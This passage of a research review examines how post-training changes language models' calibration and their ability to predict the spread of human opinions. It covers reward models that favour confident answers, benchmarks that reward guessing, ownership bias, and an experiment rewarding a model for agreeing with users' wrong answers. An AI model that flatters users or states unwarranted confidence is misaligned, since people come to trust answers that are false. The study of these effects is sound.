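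Spectrum-tuned models are not good assistants. On ordinary tests they scored about as well as their base models and generally below the instruction-tuned ones. On one set of open-ended prompts, human judges found that they gave more distinct, acceptable answers than either the base or the instruction-tuned models. On a second set, they did no better than the base models, and their answers often ignored requests such as "in five words".

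### Opinion surveys

A survey question may have no right answer, so a model is tested on how closely it matches the spread of people's answers. Researchers began comparing models with surveys in earnest in 2023, when Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues published *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They built a test called OpinionQA from about 500 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) reports that this and related research found that models matched the opinions of some groups, such as wealthy and educated people, better than others. Shapira and colleagues cite the 2023 paper as evidence that RLHF concentrates a model's opinions on those of particular groups.

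It is less clear which part of the tuning data causes such a shift. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared OLMo's leanings on 32 US Supreme Court cases with the views in its tuning data and found no significant correlation. But only 15 of the cases came up in the instruction data and 10 in the preference data, so the test could easily have missed a correlation.

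The OLMo 2 models allow a comparison of each training stage. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) asked the 7-billion-parameter version to state what share of people would choose each answer. They scored how closely its estimates matched the actual shares from 0 to 100, with a larger penalty when the estimates put people further from their actual place on the answer scale.

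| Survey | Base | After supervised tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Global Monitor (trust in science and medicine) | 82.2 | 68.6 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| OpinionQA (US public opinion) | 82.1 | 68.7 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| World Values Survey (values and morals) | 84.5 | 87.2 | 89.1 | 86.6 |

Supervised tuning caused most of the decline on the first two surveys, while results on the third improved. Kambhatla and colleagues suspect that the tuning data happened to resemble the views of people in the World Values Survey, but they did not test this. When they instead calculated the shares from five sampled answers to each question, the final model again did worse than the base model on the first two surveys and better on the third.

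These scores come from very few questions, the tenth of the project's 92 that the researchers had set aside for testing. Larger tuned models also had the opposite pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored about 90 on the first two surveys and 75 on the third. The stage-by-stage results show that the effect of tuning can depend on the survey, but they are a poor basis for predicting which surveys tuning will lower scores on.

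The final OLMo model also retained knowledge of what people think, although its immediate answers had become worse. When the researchers had it reason step by step before stating the shares, its score rose from 59.8 to 86.1 on the Wellcome survey and from 65.4 to 85.2 on OpinionQA. Both are higher than the base model's scores without reasoning.

### Describing a spread of opinions

The same distinction helps to explain why tuned models did better in a much larger comparison. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) combined 20 sets of human data, from moral dilemmas to personality tests, and scored 45 models on how well they predicted the spread of answers. Predicting an even spread scores 0, and a perfect prediction scores 100. The base version of Qwen 2.5 72B scored 13.3, and the tuned version scored 27.6. In general, tuning helped models with more than about 10 billion parameters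 and hurt smaller ones.

Hu and colleagues used the probabilities that the base models gave to the answer letters, but they asked the tuned models to write out percentages because they had found that this worked much better for tuned models. Using the method that suits each kind of model makes sense if the goal is the best forecast, but the result doesn't show that tuning improved the probabilities themselves.

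*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a tuned model may correctly describe how often each outcome should occur, yet fail to produce the outcomes at those rates when asked repeatedly. Base models given a few examples could already write out a suitable list of outcomes, so this knowledge came from pretraining.

Even with the favourable method, the benefit of tuning depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of base and tuned models and sorted the questions by the entropy of the human answers, scaled so that 0 means everyone agreed and 1 means an even split. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, roughly a 76–24 split on a two-option question. The base models did better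 on the most divided questions.

In a statistical breakdown, tuning's direct effect accounted for a gain of 6.5 points, probably because the models followed the instructions better, and narrower answers accounted for a loss of 1.7 points. The gain also includes the effect of changing how the researchers asked the question, so it isn't purely a benefit of the training. The best models also did very badly on questionnaires about Machiavellian traits and conspiracy theories, often worse than predicting an even spread of answers. That fits the idea that tuned models expect people to be more reasonable than they are.

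Centaur did less well on SimBench, where it scored 8.5. That was better than its base model but only about half the 16.6 of the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Centaur did best on questions that divided people, while ordinary tuning did best on questions where people agreed. So training on laboratory experiments carried over better to other experiments than to surveys and questionnaires.

Training a model on survey answers improves its predictions of answers to new survey questions. Suh and colleagues tuned models to match the answers that different social groups gave to more than 3,000 questions. On OpinionQA, whose questions weren't in the training data, the gap between Llama 2 7B's answers and those of real people fell from 0.173 to 0.106. Spreading predictions evenly across the possible answers would have scored 0.178, so the model was barely better than that before this training.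 The gap between two samples of real people was 0.031. The gain was about as large on surveys by a different organisation.

### Is the trade-off fundamental?

Li and colleagues argue that some conflict between predicting and acting is unavoidable. Their argument starts from planning. In reinforcement learning, the value V of a situation s is the best total reward an agent can expect from it:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

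Here R is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, and P is the chance that action a leads to the next situation s′. If the agent's actions don't affect that chance, the second term is the same for every action and planning is pointless. An agent that can control what happens next can plan much further. A model writing a long answer is in a similar position, because each token it samples becomes part of the text it continues from. It will write more coherently if it can predict its own next steps, whereas a good predictor of documents has to allow for everything an author might do. The researchers conclude that a network of fixed size must give up some of one ability to gain more of the other.

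The argument explains why a model's own writing should become more predictable, but it doesn't show that the model must get worse at predicting other people's writing. A network can behave differently in different contexts, as text-davinci-002 did when a request for a random number looked like a Python session. In the 2024 paper's measurements, the tuned models' predictions were narrow only on their own text.

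If limited capacity were the problem, larger models should lose less. The evidence is mixed. On LAMBADA, tuning lowered exact-answer accuracy by almost twelve percentage points in the small Llama 2 and by about one in the large one, as expected. But it raised the average number of wrong guesses by about 2.4 in both. The base models' advantage also grew with size in the repeated games and with newer generations in Psych-201, and a shortage of capacity wouldn't produce either pattern.

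Centaur and spectrum tuning show that training after pretraining can improve predictions of people. But they don't refute the claim, because neither produces a good general assistant. Refuting it would require a model that predicts as well as its base version and follows instructions as well as its ordinary tuned version. Sorensen and colleagues think these two aims may conflict so deeply that developers will need separate models for them.

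The trade-off exists in practice today, but the argument that it is fundamental depends on a claim about capacity that the data don't clearly support. Li and colleagues suggest that a system could avoid the trade-off by using a base model to predict what will happen and a tuned model to decide what to do. This requires access to both models, and many developers sell only the tuned one.

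## How much calibration is lost, and why are base models calibrated at all?

Overconfidence accounted for much of the extra loss when tuned models predicted people's survey answers. Researchers can measure overconfidence more directly with exam questions, because each has a known right answer.

### The GPT-4 plots

The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after post-training on the same subset of MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. It recorded the probability each version gave to A, B, C and D, grouped these probabilities into bins, and plotted the share of correct options in each bin. Post-training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) about tenfold, from 0.007 to 0.074.

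OpenAI labelled the second plot "ppo", after the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for RLHF. But the plots compare only the start and end of post-training, so they don't show which stage reduced calibration.

Including all four options makes the error look smaller than it would to someone who sees only the model's answer. Suppose a model puts all its probability on one option and is right 85% of the time. It is then 15 percentage points overconfident in its answers. Those answers make up only a quarter of the plotted probabilities, however. The other three quarters have a confidence of zero and are right 5% of the time, so

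ECE = ¼ × 0.15 + ¾ × 0.05 = 0.075

If the tuned GPT-4 was similarly extreme, an ECE of 0.074 would mean it was about 15 points overconfident in the answers it chose.

GPT-4's confidence could still be useful. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports results on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. This compares two generations of model, not a base model with its tuned version, but it shows that calibration can differ greatly between models and sets of questions.

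No leading developer seems to have published a similar comparison for its newer models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviews the technical reports and model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. None reported calibration, although the reviewers say they may have missed isolated cases elsewhere. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple published a broad comparison in 2025, but it covered other developers' open models. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's test on a closed model unless its developer gives them access to the base version.

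### Six open models

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide the clearest recent measurements, from tests of six open models on MMLU. The middle ECE column separates the effect of training from the effect of the chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with chat format | ECE, base | ECE, tuned with plain prompt | ECE, tuned with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
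| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. All six models became less well calibrated, but by very different amounts. The tuned Llama 3.1 70B was about as well calibrated as the base version of Gemma 3 27B. The tuned Gemma 3 4B had almost total confidence in its answers but got four questions in ten wrong. In each family, ECE rose at most about half as much for the larger model as for the smaller one.

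These figures are on a different scale from OpenAI's. The paper describes a score that covers all four options, as in the GPT-4 plots, but its Brier scores are too high for that. The tuned Gemma 3 4B has a Brier score of 0.416 with the chat format, but at its accuracy, a score averaged over four options whose probabilities add up to 1 couldn't exceed 0.32. The figures therefore seem to cover only the answer each model chose. On that scale, GPT-4's error after tuning would be roughly 0.15, within the range of these six models.

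For four of the six tuned models, the raw probabilities give a worse Brier score than assigning every answer the same probability, the model's average accuracy a, which can be estimated from a set of marked questions. The expected Brier score with this constant probability is a(1 − a). For the tuned Gemma 3 4B that is 0.243, far better than the 0.416 it gets with its own probabilities. Using the constant would also improve the scores of the tuned Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 4B, and very slightly that of Qwen 3 30B. It would worsen the scores of all six base models.

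### Ownership bias

A model can also judge an answer after seeing it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models each of the four options in turn and asked how likely it was to be right. They measured the probability the model gave to the word "true", or asked for either a percentage or a rating in words from "very low" to "very high". For the tuned models, they put the option either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given that answer, or in the user's message.

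Models were more confident in answers that appeared as their own, which the researchers call ownership bias. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Way of measuring confidence | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, answer shown as its own | ECE, tuned, answer shown as the user's | Extra confidence in its "own" answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 | 15.8 points |
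| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 | 18.1 points |
| Rating in words | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 | 26.8 points |

The errors are so large partly because three of every four options are wrong, so a model that gave 100% to every option would have an ECE of 0.75. A consistent model's confidence in the four options would add up to 100%. The tuned models' totals were between 198% and 315% for answers shown as their own, depending on how the researchers asked, and between 135% and 243% for answers shown as the user's.

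Flattery would have the opposite effect, raising the model's ratings of the user's answers. The researchers think the models implicitly treat their own output as reliable, on the assumption that they would only have given an answer if they were confident in it. That inference would be sensible for an answer the model had really given, but it fails here because the researchers supplied all four options, and the model would have chosen at most one of them. The ratings evidently depend on where an answer appears in the conversation rather than on who wrote it.

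The wording may also contribute. When the researchers asked for a percentage or a rating, they asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so they changed more than the answer's position.

The bias also appeared on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and a version of MMLU without listed options. It extends beyond small open models, since GPT-5.2 was 8 to 22 percentage points more confident in answers shown as its own. GPT-5.2 has no public base version to compare it with, so this result can't show how much of its overconfidence comes from tuning.

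### Why a base model is calibrated

Log loss rewards truthful probabilities, but this doesn't guarantee that pretraining will produce a calibrated model. The guarantee applies only to the ideal forecast, which no real model reaches. Pretraining also scores tokens, while a user cares about the meaning of an answer, and the loss has no term for the total probability of all the ways to say "Paris".

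Nakkiran and colleagues investigate why base models are calibrated about meanings anyway. To measure a model's confidence, they sample 50 answers to a question at temperature 1. Another language model shortens each answer and groups the answers that mean the same thing. For mathematics, a program can usually extract and compare the final results instead. If 35 of the 50 answers fall into the largest group, the model's semantic confidence is 70%. The researchers then mark only that group's answer as right or wrong, and compare confidence with accuracy.

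Their argument begins with a miscalibrated model, for example one whose largest group is right only 60% of the time when the model's confidence is 70%. The model could lower its loss by making every wording in the largest group a bit less likely whenever its confidence is 70%.

More generally, take all the questions on which the confidence is c, and let a be the share on which the largest group is right. Multiply the probability of every answer in that group by eᵗ, where t is a number of our choice, and rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The average log loss changes by

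log(1 − c + c·eᵗ) − a·t

At t = 0 the loss is unchanged, and the slope of this expression is c − a. If the model is overconfident, c is larger than a and a slightly negative t lowers the loss, while an underconfident model needs a slightly positive t. Because the curve bends upwards everywhere, t = 0 is best only when c equals a. In the example of 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, the best adjustment reduces confidence to 60% and lowers the loss by 0.023 per answer.

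The core of the paper's main theorem is that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no rule of this kind, with a value of t for each level of confidence, lowers its loss. The researchers also proved an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated exactly when such rules can lower its loss only slightly. Both results hold for any way of grouping the answers.

The theorem doesn't prove that real models have reached this point. The researchers conjecture that they have, on the assumption that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. This is a much weaker assumption than that the model is ideal, because improvements that are harder to learn may remain. An earlier proof, which Nakkiran co-wrote, partly supports the assumption. It shows that if a small network can express a set of adjustments, training a slightly larger network as well as possible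 leaves little to gain from those adjustments.

It is also unclear which adjustments are easy to learn. A language model produces one token at a time, so it can't directly lower the probability of every answer that means "Paris". It has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards. The correct change is

new probability ∝ old probability × (1 − g + g·eᵗ)

where g is the chance that the answer will end up in the largest group if that token comes next. The researchers proved that a network that can already compute these chances needs only a small extra calculation to make the adjustment. This shows that the network could represent the adjustment, but not that training would find it.

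The argument implies that a base model should be calibrated when it can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed, whether or not it can produce the right one. A model can often do this for a question about a capital city, because it can work out the likely answers before generating any words, but it may be unable to do so for a long calculation.

### Testing the explanation

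Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of trivia and factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They began each prompt with five worked examples and asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well, and more accurate models were not better calibrated. A weak model can be calibrated if its answers vary widely on the questions it can't answer. Earlier research on multiple-choice questions found that calibration improves with size, so this result may depend on how the researchers measured confidence.

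Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, mostly through overconfidence. This fits the theory, which applies only to training with log loss and so gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR. The theory doesn't predict that these methods must harm calibration, or whether any harm would be overconfidence or underconfidence.

A more specific test compared the base model Mistral 7B with two versions tuned from it, one with supervised tuning alone and one with supervised tuning followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this result, because supervised tuning uses log loss and DPO doesn't.

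The evidence does not yet show that supervised tuning is harmless. The test covers only one family of models, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite an earlier study that found instruction tuning and the use of synthetic data to be the main causes of miscalibration. The theory does not rule out harm either, because it concerns loss on new questions of the kind the model was trained on, and a model that has memorised a small set of demonstrations may do badly on those.

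Nakkiran and colleagues explain the overconfidence of some image classifiers in a similar way. Developers often keep training a classifier to improve its accuracy even after its loss on new images has begun to rise. Language model developers watch the loss during pretraining and stop before it rises. Whether they are as careful during supervised tuning will vary by project.

### When reasoning breaks calibration

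Step-by-step reasoning made even the base models badly calibrated on the mathematics problems, because it made them underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer among the 50 attempts was almost always right but often had only a modest lead. If 30 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 make scattered mistakes, the model's confidence is only 60%, even though the answer is almost certainly right.

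This result depends on grading only the most common answer. If every question followed the same pattern, a single attempt would be right 60% of the time, so 60% confidence in that attempt would be correct. The model is underconfident about the result of a vote among its answers. Tuned models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on a harder set of problems.

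The same base models were calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately, so the subject isn't the cause. Nakkiran and colleagues think the cause is that a model can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem. To test this, they took base versions of Qwen 2.5 in five sizes and trained a small add-on for each to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would give each final answer.

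The models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. Answers were hardest to predict when models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in full sentences, and calibration was poor in those cases too. This is good evidence for the theory because the add-on never used the right answers. But the evidence covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all from one model family and one set of problems, and reasoning could affect both predictability and calibration for some other reason.

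### Long answers to scientific questions

Most people now use models that write long answers, often after long reasoning. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve tuned models on science and mathematics questions, using 685,000 responses. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple word problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

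They compared four ways of measuring confidence, and three did badly. When asked for a probability, models mostly gave the same few high numbers whether or not they were right. When asked to call their own answer true or false, many gave almost all the probability to one of the two. The third method multiplies the confidence of every token in the answer, so long answers get a score near zero. If an answer has 1,000 tokens with a confidence of 99% each, the product is about 0.00004.

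The method that worked was to ask the model each question ten times and see how often its answers agreed. For arithmetic, the researchers compared the final numbers. For multiple-choice questions, they had the model reason separately about whether each option was correct, and counted how many of the ten attempts agreed. Answers that came up more often were right more often, for all kinds of model and question tested.

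Müller and colleagues take this as evidence that calibration about meanings survives in long reasoning. That seems to contradict Nakkiran and colleagues' results on mathematics, but the two findings are easier to reconcile than they look. One of Müller and colleagues' main measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which doesn't detect consistent underconfidence. A model that was right 80% of the time at 60% confidence, 90% at 80% and always at 100% would have a perfect correlation. The researchers also judged the calibration plots to be well aligned, but three-quarters of the options in the multiple-choice tests were wrong, and many were probably easy to reject. The study firmly supports using agreement to decide which answers to trust, but it is weaker evidence that 70% agreement means a 70% chance of being right.

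The long-answer tests didn't include base models, because base models couldn't follow the tasks well enough, so the results can't show that tuning caused the failures. A separate experiment measured the probabilities that base and tuned models gave to the letters A to D on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Tuning increased expected calibration error (ECE) in most model families, and many tuned models put nearly all their probability on a single letter. Mistral's own tuned models were an exception.

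Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral committed to one option early and gave its letter almost all the probability. Qwen 3 and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 weighed several options, and their probabilities were calibrated about as well as those of base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how each company trains its models to reason, but they couldn't test this because the details aren't public.

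Letter probabilities also measure something narrower after reasoning than before it. A model that has just written a page in favour of B will probably write B next, even if it would have reached C on another attempt. Its uncertainty shows up as differences between attempts, which helps to explain why agreement between them works better as a measure.

The comparison with base models also has a weakness. The researchers tried four prompts and chose the one that worked best on average. With that prompt, tuned models gave 99% of their probability to the four letters, but base models gave only 24%. Another prompt would have raised the base models' share to 59%. The researchers forced every model to choose a letter and rescaled the probabilities, so the base models' results come from a small and perhaps unrepresentative part of their predictions.

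### Where base models do badly

Base models are poorly calibrated when they state their confidence. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, their average ECE was 0.39 when they gave a percentage and 0.34 when they chose a rating in words, while the probabilities of their answer letters were far better calibrated. The theory doesn't cover stated confidence. When a base model is asked how sure it is, it predicts what a person would write, which may have little to do with whether the model's answer is right. The tuned models usually did even worse on these two measures, but there was less calibration to lose than on letter probabilities.

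Pretraining also does not train a model to be calibrated about facts that its training text gets wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their theory to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because its questions are unlike typical training text. Tuning can at least improve accuracy on these questions. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows that the base model scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA and improved by a large margin after RLHF, though OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data contained the test questions.

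## What makes tuned models overconfident, and is their sense of uncertainty lost?

The theory of base-model calibration explains why RLHF, DPO and RLVR can harm calibration, but not why the result is usually overconfidence. Researchers have proposed several more specific causes, including biases in reward models and the way tests score "I don't know", but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Tuned models seem to keep more information about their uncertainty than their answers and raw probabilities suggest.

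### Reward models that prefer confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of better and worse answers from a standard test of reward models and added a confidence score out of ten to each answer. Given two copies of the same answer, one with a score from 7 to 10 and the other from 0 to 3, the reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even when the answer was the worse of its pair. When the better answer had a low score and the worse one a high score, the models preferred the worse answer much more often than they had without scores.

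Training against such a reward model should teach a language model to claim high confidence. To test this, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B with PPO twice, once without asking for confidence in any prompt and once asking for it in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The table shows the results on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, when the models answered without reasoning first.

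| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| PPO, prompts never ask for confidence | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 |

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence was about 93% after supervised tuning, 94% after ordinary PPO and almost 100% when the prompts included a request for confidence. In the last case, confidence was near 100% for almost every answer, so AUROC was close to 0.5, the value for random guessing.

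Leng and colleagues' results show that PPO harmed calibration mainly when training included confidence prompts, although their paper describes ordinary PPO as harmful too. Across six test sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning, ordinary PPO lowered Llama's ECE in nine of twelve comparisons, mostly because accuracy rose, while PPO with confidence prompts raised it in nine. The bias therefore did the most harm when the reward model was scoring answers that stated a confidence level. Correcting the reward model's preference before training cut the ECE on CommonsenseQA to 0.121, which supports this explanation. The differences for Mistral 7B were smaller and less consistent.

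The study used numerical scores, which rarely appear in ordinary preference data. It's plausible that reward models also favour words such as "definitely", but the study didn't test that.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

RLVR typically rewards only correct answers, so a model's stated confidence goes unsupervised, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. This lack of supervision explains why training doesn't correct overconfidence, but not why training would create it.

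For the probabilities behind an answer, though, right-or-wrong rewards do push towards extremes. Suppose a model has to say whether an answer is correct, the true chance is p, and the model says "yes" with probability q. If a correct judgement earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

This is highest at q = 1 if p is above one half and at q = 0 if p is below it, so right-or-wrong rewards should make confidence jump from 0 to 1 when accuracy passes 50%. Log loss is instead lowest at q = p.

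Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) show this jump in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same material from classification, mathematics and trivia tasks: supervised tuning, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. The material included judgements of whether the model's own answers were correct. For trivia and mathematics, they used the probability of "yes" in such a judgement as the model's confidence. The table sorts the trivia answers into tenths, from least to most confident.

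| Tenth of answers | Supervised: confidence | Supervised: share right | GRPO: confidence | GRPO: share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 0.23 | 15% | 0.00 | 17% |
| 5th | 0.46 | 44% | 0.01 | 44% |
| 6th | 0.64 | 64% | 0.96 | 67% |
| 7th | 0.78 | 81% | 1.00 | 79% |
| 9th | 0.91 | 96% | 1.00 | 93% |

The GRPO model's confidence jumped between the fifth and sixth tenths, where accuracy passed 50%. A model like this is underconfident about its weaker answers and overconfident about its stronger ones.

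Averages over all seven tasks tell a less simple story:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues say that GRPO and DPO degraded the model's confidence, yet ECE fell under both. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy for a model that is nearly always certain. That accounts for most of the change under GRPO, where accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points and ECE fell by 2.8. But Qwen's developers had already used GRPO on the starting model, so the experiment can't show how much overconfidence reinforcement learning originally caused. The DPO run is also a poor guide to ordinary DPO, because the rejected answers were random wrong labels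 or empty strings instead of answers that people had judged worse.

The supervised run in effect repaired a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. For mathematics and trivia, the researchers sampled the model's own solutions and kept those that reached the right answer. Training on these solutions raised accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 92.5% to 94.6%. Training on the solutions supplied with GSM8K instead lowered it to 83.1%, apparently because the unfamiliar style disrupted the model's reasoning.

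The repair made the model's confidence more useful. The researchers had the model look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions that led to a lookup rose from 2% to 84% for the repaired model, but only from 25% to 31% for the original, because few of the original's answers had intermediate confidence. However, the training included labelled examples from the same tasks as the tests, and taught the same judgements that the researchers used to measure confidence, so the results don't show that the repair carries over to other subjects.

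### No credit for "I don't know"

Tests can create a similar incentive. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing is always the best policy, because a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining. Of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The other gave partial credit, though perhaps less than for an answer with factual errors.

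They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is above t. With t = 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose three points on average by answering.

This is an argument about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues didn't test it by training models under different marking schemes. It explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence, because a model could give its best guess, add that it is only 30% sure, and still get credit for a correct answer.

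When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. None of the replies expressed doubt, but the disagreement between them showed that the model was uncertain.

A calibrated base model would also get such questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound on its errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Tuning can avoid these errors by teaching the model to say "I don't know", but then its probabilities no longer match the training text. Developers therefore want tuning to cause some loss of calibration in this sense.

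### Agreement with the user

Tuning on human preferences can also teach a model to agree with users who are wrong, which might inflate its confidence in false claims. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this by using GRPO to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt, with a bonus for confident wording. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the model's expected calibration error was 0.097 before this training and 0.103 afterwards, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38). A control model with supervised tuning on correct trivia answers had an error of 0.099.

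So there was no collapse, despite the title, but the experiment was a weak test. Sahoo notes that the model often resisted the planted answers before training, and that the training was brief. The reward also depended on agreement and wording, while the test measured the probabilities the model gave to answer letters on questions where no user had expressed a view. Agreement-seeking is still a plausible cause of overconfidence, but there is little evidence for it.

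### Sharpened or scrambled?

A model that assigns 99% confidence to answers that are right 85% of the time may still be less confident in the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If so, its confidence is still informative, and only the scale needs correcting.

The classic evidence for this comes from Anthropic. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that an RLHF model looked very badly calibrated, but that raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different tests. A temperature T changes each probability as follows:

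new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

On a question with two options, T = 2.5 turns a confidence of 0.9 into 0.71, 0.99 into 0.86 and 0.999 into 0.94. All three fall, but their order stays the same. (With more options, the order of confidence across questions can shift slightly, but the order of the options within a question can't.)

A single temperature couldn't have fixed the calibration if tuning had scrambled this order. Suppose answers with 99% confidence were right 71% of the time, and answers with 90% confidence were right 86% of the time. At any temperature, the model would still be more confident in the answers that were less often right, so no temperature could calibrate both groups. A single temperature worked on three tests, which suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the model's probabilities.

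Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning. The result is also consistent with janus's finding that a higher temperature failed to restore variety in text-davinci-002, because choosing among a few listed options is much simpler than writing freely, where every sampled token affects the rest of the answer.

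Newer models also seem to keep much of their ability to rank answers by how likely they are to be right. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Xie and colleagues found that the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave nine-tenths of its answers a confidence that rounded to 1.000, so a user who saw only the rounded figures couldn't tell which of those answers were more doubtful. But when the researchers sorted these answers by unrounded confidence, accuracy rose steadily from 65% in the lowest group to almost 100% in the highest.

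Some evidence suggests that tuning also causes a real loss in the model's sense of uncertainty. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports that RLHF generally made Llama 2 70B less calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, although the paper's measure of separation also depends on overall accuracy. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, DPO lowered AUROC by about 0.02. Sharpening explains most of the damage in these studies, but perhaps not all.

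### Reading uncertainty from internal activity

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that its developers had trained with reinforcement learning to forecast news events. The model reads news articles, reasons, and gives an answer with a probability. It was right about 37% of the time, but its average stated confidence was about 50%. When sampled at higher temperatures, its repeated answers agreed 30% of the time instead of 66%, but its stated confidence barely changed.

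The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to predict whether each forecast would prove correct. The probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. When the model stated 93%, for example, it was right only 70% of the time. The probe also did better than the stated probabilities on sports questions and on questions from Al Jazeera news stories, which differed from its training data.

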